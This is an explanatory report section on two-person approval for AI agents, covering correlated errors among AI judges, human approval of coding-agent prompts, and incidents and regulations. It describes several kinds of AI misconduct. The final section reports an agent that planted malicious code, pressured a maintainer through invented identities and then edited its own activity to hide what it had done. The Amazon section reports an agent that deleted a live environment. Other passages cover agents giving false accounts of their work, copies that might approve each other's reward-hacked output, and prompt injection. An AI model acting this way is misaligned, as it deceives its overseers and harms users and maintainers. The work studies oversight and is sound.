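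Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with 130 models. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also had nine models mark other models' answers, and every one gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. One judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family but 67% from a more accurate rival model. An AI approver that compares a proposal with its own answer will pass the errors it would have made.

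Two studies from 2026 convert such correlations into an effective number of votes, using the Kish formula from the section on probability. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. By the formula, the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent voters. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered made their errors more alike. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies.

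Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Their main group had ten judges, made by prompting each of five small models in two ways. They also tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

| Judges | Average correlation between errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
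| Five small models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models were correct about 92% of the time. If two approvers each err on 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both err on about 4.8% of cases. The second approver then catches about 40% of the first one's errors, while an independent approver with the same error rate would catch 92%.

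People are not fully independent either. In Westbrook's trial with nurses, the pairs performed as if their mistakes had a correlation of about 0.5. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4 and 6 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. But Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool of 100 for each item instead of following the same ten people, which removes any tendency of particular people to err together. Two managers who have worked in the same office for years are probably less independent than these randomly drawn annotators.

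### How much of the correlation is real

Errors in the answer key can make good models look more alike than they are. Suppose two models each err independently on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and the key is wrong on 3%. Both models will usually be marked wrong on the questions where the key is wrong, so their recorded errors will have a correlation of about 0.33. As models improve, a larger share of their recorded errors comes from the key, which could explain some of the link between accuracy and similarity.

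Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of their labels at random and found that the correlation among the ten judges barely changed. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few faulty labels made little difference. The effect could be much larger for models that are right 92% of the time. Still, faulty labels can't explain all of the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of about 0.3 on simple, carefully checked factual statements, and Ron and colleagues could trace most of the joint failures they found to a specific error in the code.

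Question difficulty could also explain the correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for it and found the leading models' errors just as correlated on one dataset and slightly less correlated on another. However, they measured difficulty by which questions the small models got wrong, and different questions may be difficult for large models.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a still higher correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' older models on 568 questions about future events. Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which accounts for part of the correlation. By this measure, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular blind spot. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to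 0.3, but those figures come from other research.

### Why a model from another family adds so little

An organisation that wants a more independent AI approver might buy one from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this idea by having 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers took each model's verdict from its text answer and also from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from the model's internal activity.

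With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Pairing models from different families reduces false agreement only slightly, because correlation causes only part of it and the rest would occur by chance. The researchers excluded two families with only one model each from this comparison, since those models could appear only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. With the first kind of probe, false agreement from correlation was 4.9% for same-family pairs and 3.8% for mixed pairs, while false agreement from chance was about the same, at 4.9% and 5.1%.

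The chance overlap was large because these models misjudged about a fifth of the claims. For two approvers who each err on only 1% of cases, chance overlap is negligible, and lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut false agreement by more than a quarter. Diversity therefore helps accurate approvers more than this experiment suggests, provided that accurate models from different companies make different errors, which the results for the three leading models give little reason to expect.

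False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, varying far more than it did across families. A company choosing a second approver would learn more from testing the pair on its own kind of cases than from knowing who developed the models. On average, the second model disagreed with about 40% of the more accurate model's wrong acceptances, and the rest passed both.

### A lower bound that needs no answer key

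All these measurements require somebody to know the right answers, which a company approving live payments usually doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving each model two statements, exactly one of which must be true, and asking about them separately. In one of their examples, the statements are that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Even without knowing which statement is true, a company can tell that a model that accepts both has made an error, and that two models that each accept both have made the same error.

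Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true statement. The actual rate of false agreement is 10%, but an observer without the answers can be sure only that it is at least 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which looks like a correct answer to the observer.

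The bound can prove that two approvers share errors but never that they don't. A model that always answers consistently could be wrong every time, and the bound would stay at zero. For example, a company might ask two AI approvers whether a bank account belongs to the supplier and, separately, whether it belongs to somebody else. This would expose models that tend to agree with whatever they read, but not a good forgery, because both models would answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

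### The case for AI approvers all the same

Two human approvers are usually not both careful and independent, so the correlations are not a strong reason to reject AI approvers. The nurses in Sydney independently checked only 1% of the doses that required it, and an officer at Minot slept through a watch. Software doesn't get tired or bored, so it can examine the thousandth invoice of the day as carefully as the first. It also answers in seconds or minutes, which makes a second check practical for many actions that would never justify a manager's time.

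A company also controls what an AI approver sees. It can hide the first party's answer every time, which hospitals have failed to do with nurses. It can also supply separate information, such as the supplier's registered account number or a decoded version of the instruction that Bybit's signers could not read. Two copies of one model with different evidence may protect better against a forged invoice than two different models reading the same forgery.

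AI approvers are also easier to test. In the earlier example, 200 fake payments would produce only about five joint failures, too few for a reliable estimate. The company could test an AI approver on 20,000 fake payments, far more than any manager would review, and expect about 500 joint failures.

Accuracy may also matter more than diversity. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced text answers with probes, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the text answers' errors, so the gain came entirely from higher accuracy. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, despite being equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. A mixed group of eleven models, equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, reached 91.5%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed group did better, with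 71.3% against 68%.

Kohli found that the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel. This result counts less against two-key rules than against majority votes, in which several weak judges can overrule a strong one. A two-key rule requires everyone's consent, so a weak second approver can add needless refusals but cannot approve an action that the strong one refused.

The larger doubt is whether these numbers apply to approving actions. In most of the tests, models answered fixed questions, whereas a real approver has to judge a command or payment that another agent has proposed, often with a long record of earlier steps and a plausible explanation attached. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. They could also be less correlated if the approver has tools or records that the proposer lacked. None of the experiments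 measured how often a hidden instruction that takes over one model also takes over a second. That may be the most important correlation for an agent that reads email from strangers.

### Shared motives

All the failures described so far in this section were mistakes. An approver that accepted a forged invoice would have refused it had it known the invoice was forged, so better information or a more accurate model can help. Neither helps when the approver recognises that an action is wrong but approves it anyway because it serves an aim the approver shares with the proposer.

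A corrupt clerk usually has to recruit a partner to get around a two-person rule. Two copies of an AI model have the same training, so if that training gave one copy a tendency to pursue something other than what the operator wants, the other has it too. Neither copy needs to recruit the other, and there may be no messages between them for an auditor to find. Models from different companies could also have similar tendencies if the companies train them in similar ways.

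Reinforcement learning, a common training method, could produce such a tendency. A grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader can't distinguish sound work from work that only looks sound, the model may learn to aim for a high score instead of sound work.

An agent with this tendency might produce work that looks finished and hide a problem that would lower its score. A copy of the agent reviewing the work might approve it for the same reason, particularly if it had learned that approvals score well. This is an inference from how the training works, and none of the studies of correlated errors tested whether two models would act on a shared motive.

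The remedy in Gujarat was to give auditors different incentives by paying them from a central fund. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an approver trained with rewards for finding real faults and penalties for missing them. Choosing a model from a different company would achieve little if both models had learned to please similar graders.

### Why agents in teams check less

Copies can also let bad work through without sharing a bad aim. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, one project manager and eight programmers, running on the same model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No agent or team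 could do both, so each had to decide how much safety to give up.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the lone agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so using a more capable model does not reliably make a team safer or less safe.

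The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency, seen in studies of human bystanders, to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished system was safe. When they did notice harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. The same model had behaved more safely alone, so its training alone can't explain the failure. The division of labour triggered it, much as it did among the crews at Minot.

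Srinivasan and colleagues then added a second approval, so that no programmer could finish a piece of work until a reviewer accepted it. All the reviewers ran on the same model as the programmers. The researchers tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system or telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety.

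Naming one agent as safety lead worked better. This agent had to make sure that the finished system met the safety goal and could change any file. This alone was effective for three of the five models. When the manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, the teams' results returned to the single-agent range for every model.

The experiment is a limited test of two-key rules. All five models came from one company, and the agents faced a deliberate conflict between money and safety in which no single action was plainly forbidden. A reviewer who must refuse any payment to an unknown account has a clearer job. But the result fits the evidence from people that a second approval adds little if the approver takes responsibility only for the part they review. An operator who adds an AI approver should specify what it must verify about the outcome and give it the authority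 to stop the whole action.

### What nobody has measured about copies

If two copies of a model receive the same text and answer without randomness, they will normally give the same verdict, so the second approval adds nothing. In practice, the copies differ in their instructions, their evidence and the random choices they make while writing. No one knows how much independence these differences create when the copies review proposed actions.

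Existing measurements address this question only indirectly. Hossain and colleagues trained one model twice with different random starting conditions, and the two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Their main group used each small model with two different prompts. Errors were slightly less alike within a model family than across families on one dataset, and clearly more alike on another. Srinivasan and colleagues had copies of a model approve each other's work, but they measured the safety of the final system, not how often a reviewer accepted a piece of work it should have refused.

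A direct test would start with a set of proposed actions, some of which an approver ought to refuse. One copy of a model would propose or endorse them, and researchers would ask for approval from another copy, a different company's model and a trained person. They would repeat the test with and without the proposer's explanation, and with and without a separate source of information. The set should include honest errors, hidden instructions from an attacker, and actions that break a rule but would earn a high score in training. Copies might do fairly well on the honest errors but fail together on the other two kinds, a difference that a single average would hide.

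## How well people act as the second key for AI agents

When an AI agent pauses for approval, the person who gave it the task usually holds the second key. People don't share an AI model's training, so their mistakes should differ from a second model's. That independence helps little if they approve nearly everything. In 2026, Anthropic tested how often people approve something dangerous.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

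Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it used to show an approval prompt before running a command or changing a file. In "auto mode", an AI classifier allows or blocks these actions instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans in August 2026 and explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

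Its main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of them blocked, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

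| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If commands had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, they would together have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the classifier missed. At five seconds each, that would take more than 240 hours.

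The two keys failed almost independently. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier allowed 11.0%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, about 100 commands would have passed both. In fact 110 did, which gives a correlation of about 0.09, compared with an average of 0.56 for the three leading AI models in the previous section.

The human key added almost nothing because the testers refused so few dangerous commands. Even if their misses had been uncorrelated with the classifier's, they would have caught only about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, and the two together would have blocked 90.5%. An independent person who refused half of the dangerous commands would have raised that to 94.5%.

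### How much of the weakness is fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed level. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since testers who got through 50 prompts might have been approving prompts quickly from the start. It also doesn't explain why testers missed about 83% of the early commands.

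One reason may be that the testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which often makes people more careful. Each tester also faced only one planted command, so the results can't show whether a few people catch nearly everything, which a company choosing an approver would want to know.

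Anthropic ran the test on its own product and benefits if customers let its agents work longer. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agreed that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't work. But he pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about resisting prompt injection.

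In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless. More worryingly, many users turn off some or all of the prompts, like the workers in Norman's example who prop open a locked door. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users have at some point switched off the checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

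Developers describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, and 47.7% said they read them carefully. About a third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Focusing on these requests saves effort on harmless ones, but it won't help when a dangerous command looks routine.

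Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. However, users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and they may choose manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't the rate of harm in ordinary use.

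### Everyday actions described in plain language

Shell commands are hard to read, so people might do better with actions they know from daily life. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's request and 7 went beyond it. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

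Each participant used one of three designs. Some approved or refused each of the 18 actions individually. Others decided on only ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, because a model allowed the other eight. The rest began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

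The table gives the share of prompts that people approved for actions outside the task.

| Action outside the task | Person decides every action | Model filters first | Person sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
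| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who set rules had the weakest protection, blocking 40% of the actions outside the task, compared with 60% for people who decided every action and 54% for those with a model filter. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 actions outside the task that went ahead at a prompt.

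The approval rates may exaggerate how lenient the rule-setters were, because anyone who chose "never" for a category no longer saw those prompts. Yan also recruited 19 of the 35 rule-setters later, without random assignment, but the gap in blocking was slightly larger among the 94 people who were originally randomly assigned.

Approving an action outside the task isn't always a mistake. A traveller may be glad to accept the assistant's offer to call the airport. But the rule-setters sometimes contradicted themselves, approving 24 of the 56 prompts they saw for kinds of action they had earlier said an assistant should never take on its own initiative.

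The model filter found all seven actions outside the task and cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten, yet people still approved almost half of those seven actions. Fewer, better-chosen prompts therefore didn't make them stricter, although 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. The simulation also put no real money or messages at risk. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so an approver's confidence is poor evidence that the approval works.

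### Approving a plan instead of each step

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge than a single command out of context because it is written in ordinary language and concerns the user's own goal. The user also has to make only one decision instead of dozens.

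The 39% suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how well they detect danger, since a user may reject a safe plan because it would produce the wrong design. Agents can also depart from their plans. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. If the agent later reads a web page with hidden instructions, the approved plan gives the user no warning of them. Plan approval would protect users better if software enforced the plan, for example by blocking any file or recipient that isn't in it.

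Experienced users seem to prefer a few larger decisions. In the survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* by Bengio and colleagues cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can limit damage, but it isn't a second key, because the agent doesn't have to wait for the user and may, for example, delete a file before the user reacts.

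### When more review lowers safety

Sending more actions to a person can let more dangerous ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simple model to show how this could happen. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score, sends the higher-scoring ones to a human reviewer and lets the others run. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of, say, 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

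If the guard sends the reviewer too few actions, dangerous ones run without review. If it sends too many, harmless requests tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. Turan ran the model on 125 sample actions, and the table shows the results for reviewers with different capacities.

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
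|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If a strict guard sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, the reviewer would have to check 44 of them before reaching the malicious one. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews would then approve the malicious action 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26% of harmless actions, the reviewer would check about 13 first and still be fresh enough to catch the malicious one.

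These results come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of people. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve, and two-thirds of the sample actions needed approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary work. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If real reviewers are that weak, improving the guard matters much more than adjusting how many prompts it sends.

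Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including security flaws that had not yet caused harm. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains.

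Failures in the software around the model played a part in 218 reports and errors by the model in 168, so the reviewer was often only part of the problem. Like the payment cases, these reports don't give a failure rate. In 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether users had recovered from the damage, some or all of the loss was permanent.

Zhong and colleagues propose moving the human decision to the end of the agent's work. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user has reviewed them together. The user sees the file system's record of which files changed and can discard the changes before they become permanent. The agent can also inspect and undo its own changes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the user could still reject it in the other three. Discarding changes can restore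 edited or deleted files but cannot undo a password leak, so the system asks for approval before an agent reads sensitive files.

### When a human key is worth having

Using a person as the second key is most likely to be worthwhile when they make few decisions, the stakes are high, the consequences are easy to understand, and their information doesn't come from the agent alone. None of these studies tested all four conditions together, but each condition has some support.

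Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, a business's live systems. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, supports this advice by reporting that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, may not want the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what they meant, so their approval adds information that the classifier lacks.

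Someone who receives two such requests a week can spend ten minutes on each, which should produce a better check than dozens of quick clicks. But Anthropic's study didn't test careful, occasional review by people responsible for the system. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on agents for long periods lose the skills they need to oversee them, so an approver who makes few decisions may need to keep doing some of the work by hand.

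A reviewer also needs to see what an action would lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

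The researchers had 80 people judge such requests, half of them unsafe, with 20 people using each of four displays. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3%, and those who saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps as well approved 32.5%. The last group saw the same facts organised into a statement of the consequences and approved 24.2%, but the difference from the third group could be due to chance.

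Reviewers who saw the statement of consequences typically took 33 seconds per decision, compared with 16 seconds with the conventional prompt. They also refused slightly more legitimate requests, and still approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably miss more.

A separate program produced the log and the statement of consequences by recording what the agent's tools had done, without using the agent's account. This matters because agents can be wrong about their own work. Agents carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the reports of file damage where their reaction was known, and gave a false account in 11%. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool output, partly so that the agent can't talk it into approving. When Anthropic included them, the classifier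 did worse on its test of agents exceeding their instructions.

Human reviewers usually see the agent's explanations and may believe them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), people completed tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Most noticed nothing wrong, even when warnings interrupted their work, and technical experts did no better than others. A reviewer who starts from the agent's summary is primed to agree with it, like a nurse who hears the drug's name before checking the label.

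An organisation can test whether its own reviewers are any better. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals, like the fake payments described earlier, and using software to stop them before they take effect.

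## Rules and incidents where AI agents meet a second approval

Lawmakers and companies have begun to require a person's approval before an AI system's output takes effect. One person's approval satisfies most of these rules, but the European Union's rule on biometric identification requires two people.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Its fifth paragraph adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

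If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned fans, two trained staff members would each have to confirm the match before anyone turned the visitor away. This requirement is stricter than NIST's dual authorisation control, which doesn't require either approver to understand what they are approving.

The rule does less to ensure that the two people judge independently. According to the Act's explanatory notes, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, both can come from the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system. It could also be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. A log can prove that two accounts confirmed the match, but not that the second person examined the images before learning the first person's answer.

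False matches are also likely to be hard cases. The system searches a large database for the faces most similar to the one on camera, so a wrongly matched person will often resemble the right one, and both members of staff may well be misled by the resemblance. If each wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and their errors were independent, 4% would get past both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, about the same as for the nurses in Westbrook's trial, 12% would.

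The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police looking for an abducted child may not have time to find a second trained officer. But the exception can remove the second check where a mistake does the most harm, because a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its application to these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore install a system in November 2027 and never need the second person, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

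### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

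Human control is a lower standard than a two-person rule because one person deciding alone satisfies it. The American president can already order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. The statement opposes letting a computer decide to launch, but it gives nobody the power to refuse that order.

American law sets a similar standard. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One safeguard is the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". Two-officer crews below the president already take those actions when they authenticate the order and turn the keys. The section does not specify how many people must act, and it sets no penalty.

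Leaving the final decision to a human also doesn't ensure that the person has reliable information. In the same section, Congress saw opportunities for AI to make early-warning networks more secure. If the military also used AI to interpret the warnings, a false alarm could mislead the president and every adviser at once, even with a human still in control. A second person would help more if they had a separate source, such as radar data that the AI system had not processed.

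Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons. They agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "Involved" is weaker than "in control", since an officer who only receives a notification is arguably involved. Bessent first said the agreement covered any military decision that AI makes, then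 said it covered only major actions. By late November neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### Amazon's missing second approval

At Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, engineers normally need a second person's approval before they change a live system. In December 2025 an AI coding agent called Kiro made a destructive change without that approval. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro work on a system, and that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment (the running software and settings behind a service). A tool that customers use to examine their cloud spending was down for 13 hours in part of mainland China.

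Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated such agents as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. An access control system checks whether the account behind a request is allowed to make it. The engineer's account had permission to delete the environment, so Kiro could delete it too. Only a rule requiring a second person to approve the deletion, whoever requested it, would have stopped the agent.

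Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that any developer tool or manual command could have caused the same problem. It added that the outage affected a single service in one region.

The two accounts largely agree on what went wrong. The engineer's permissions were broad enough to delete the environment, and nobody else had to approve the deletion. Amazon is right that a person could have done the same damage by hand. But excessive permissions are more dangerous when an agent can use them, because an agent can take far more actions in a day than an engineer and may choose a drastic solution that the engineer would not have considered.

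If the operator is responsible for what the agent does, as "user error" implies, the two should count as one party under AWS's approval rule. The operator's click on Kiro's prompt is a useful check on the agent, but it cannot also serve as the colleague's approval. Otherwise any engineer could get around the rule by asking an agent to do the work.

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This restores the second person's approval, whether an engineer or an agent makes the change. Amazon could also apply least privilege by giving each agent its own account without permission to delete live environments.

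After other incidents in which it lost orders, Amazon added another sign-off rule, under which senior engineers review AI-assisted changes. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* quotes internal documents that described a "trend of incidents" linked to changes made with the help of generative AI. Amazon, however, said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

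In the wiki case, the engineer and the agent both supported the action, but their agreement meant little because the engineer relied on the agent, which relied on an outdated wiki page. A senior engineer who knows how the system works now could catch such a mistake, but one who checks the change against the same wiki would probably approve it.

### Invented identities and a real maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to obtain a second approval by deception during a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.

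In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project. The change needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The agent used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

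These counts can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without breaking the rules. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it can't yet tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

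The invented identities could argue for the change, but their approvals would not have counted. GitHub, where the agent made its proposal, counts an approval towards a project's required number only if it comes from an account with permission to change the project. If a project accepted approvals from any account, an agent with three accounts could meet a quorum of three. The accounts' errors would have a correlation of 1, so by the Kish formula they would be worth one vote, however many the agent created. A quorum therefore protects a project only if somebody has verified that the approvers are different parties.

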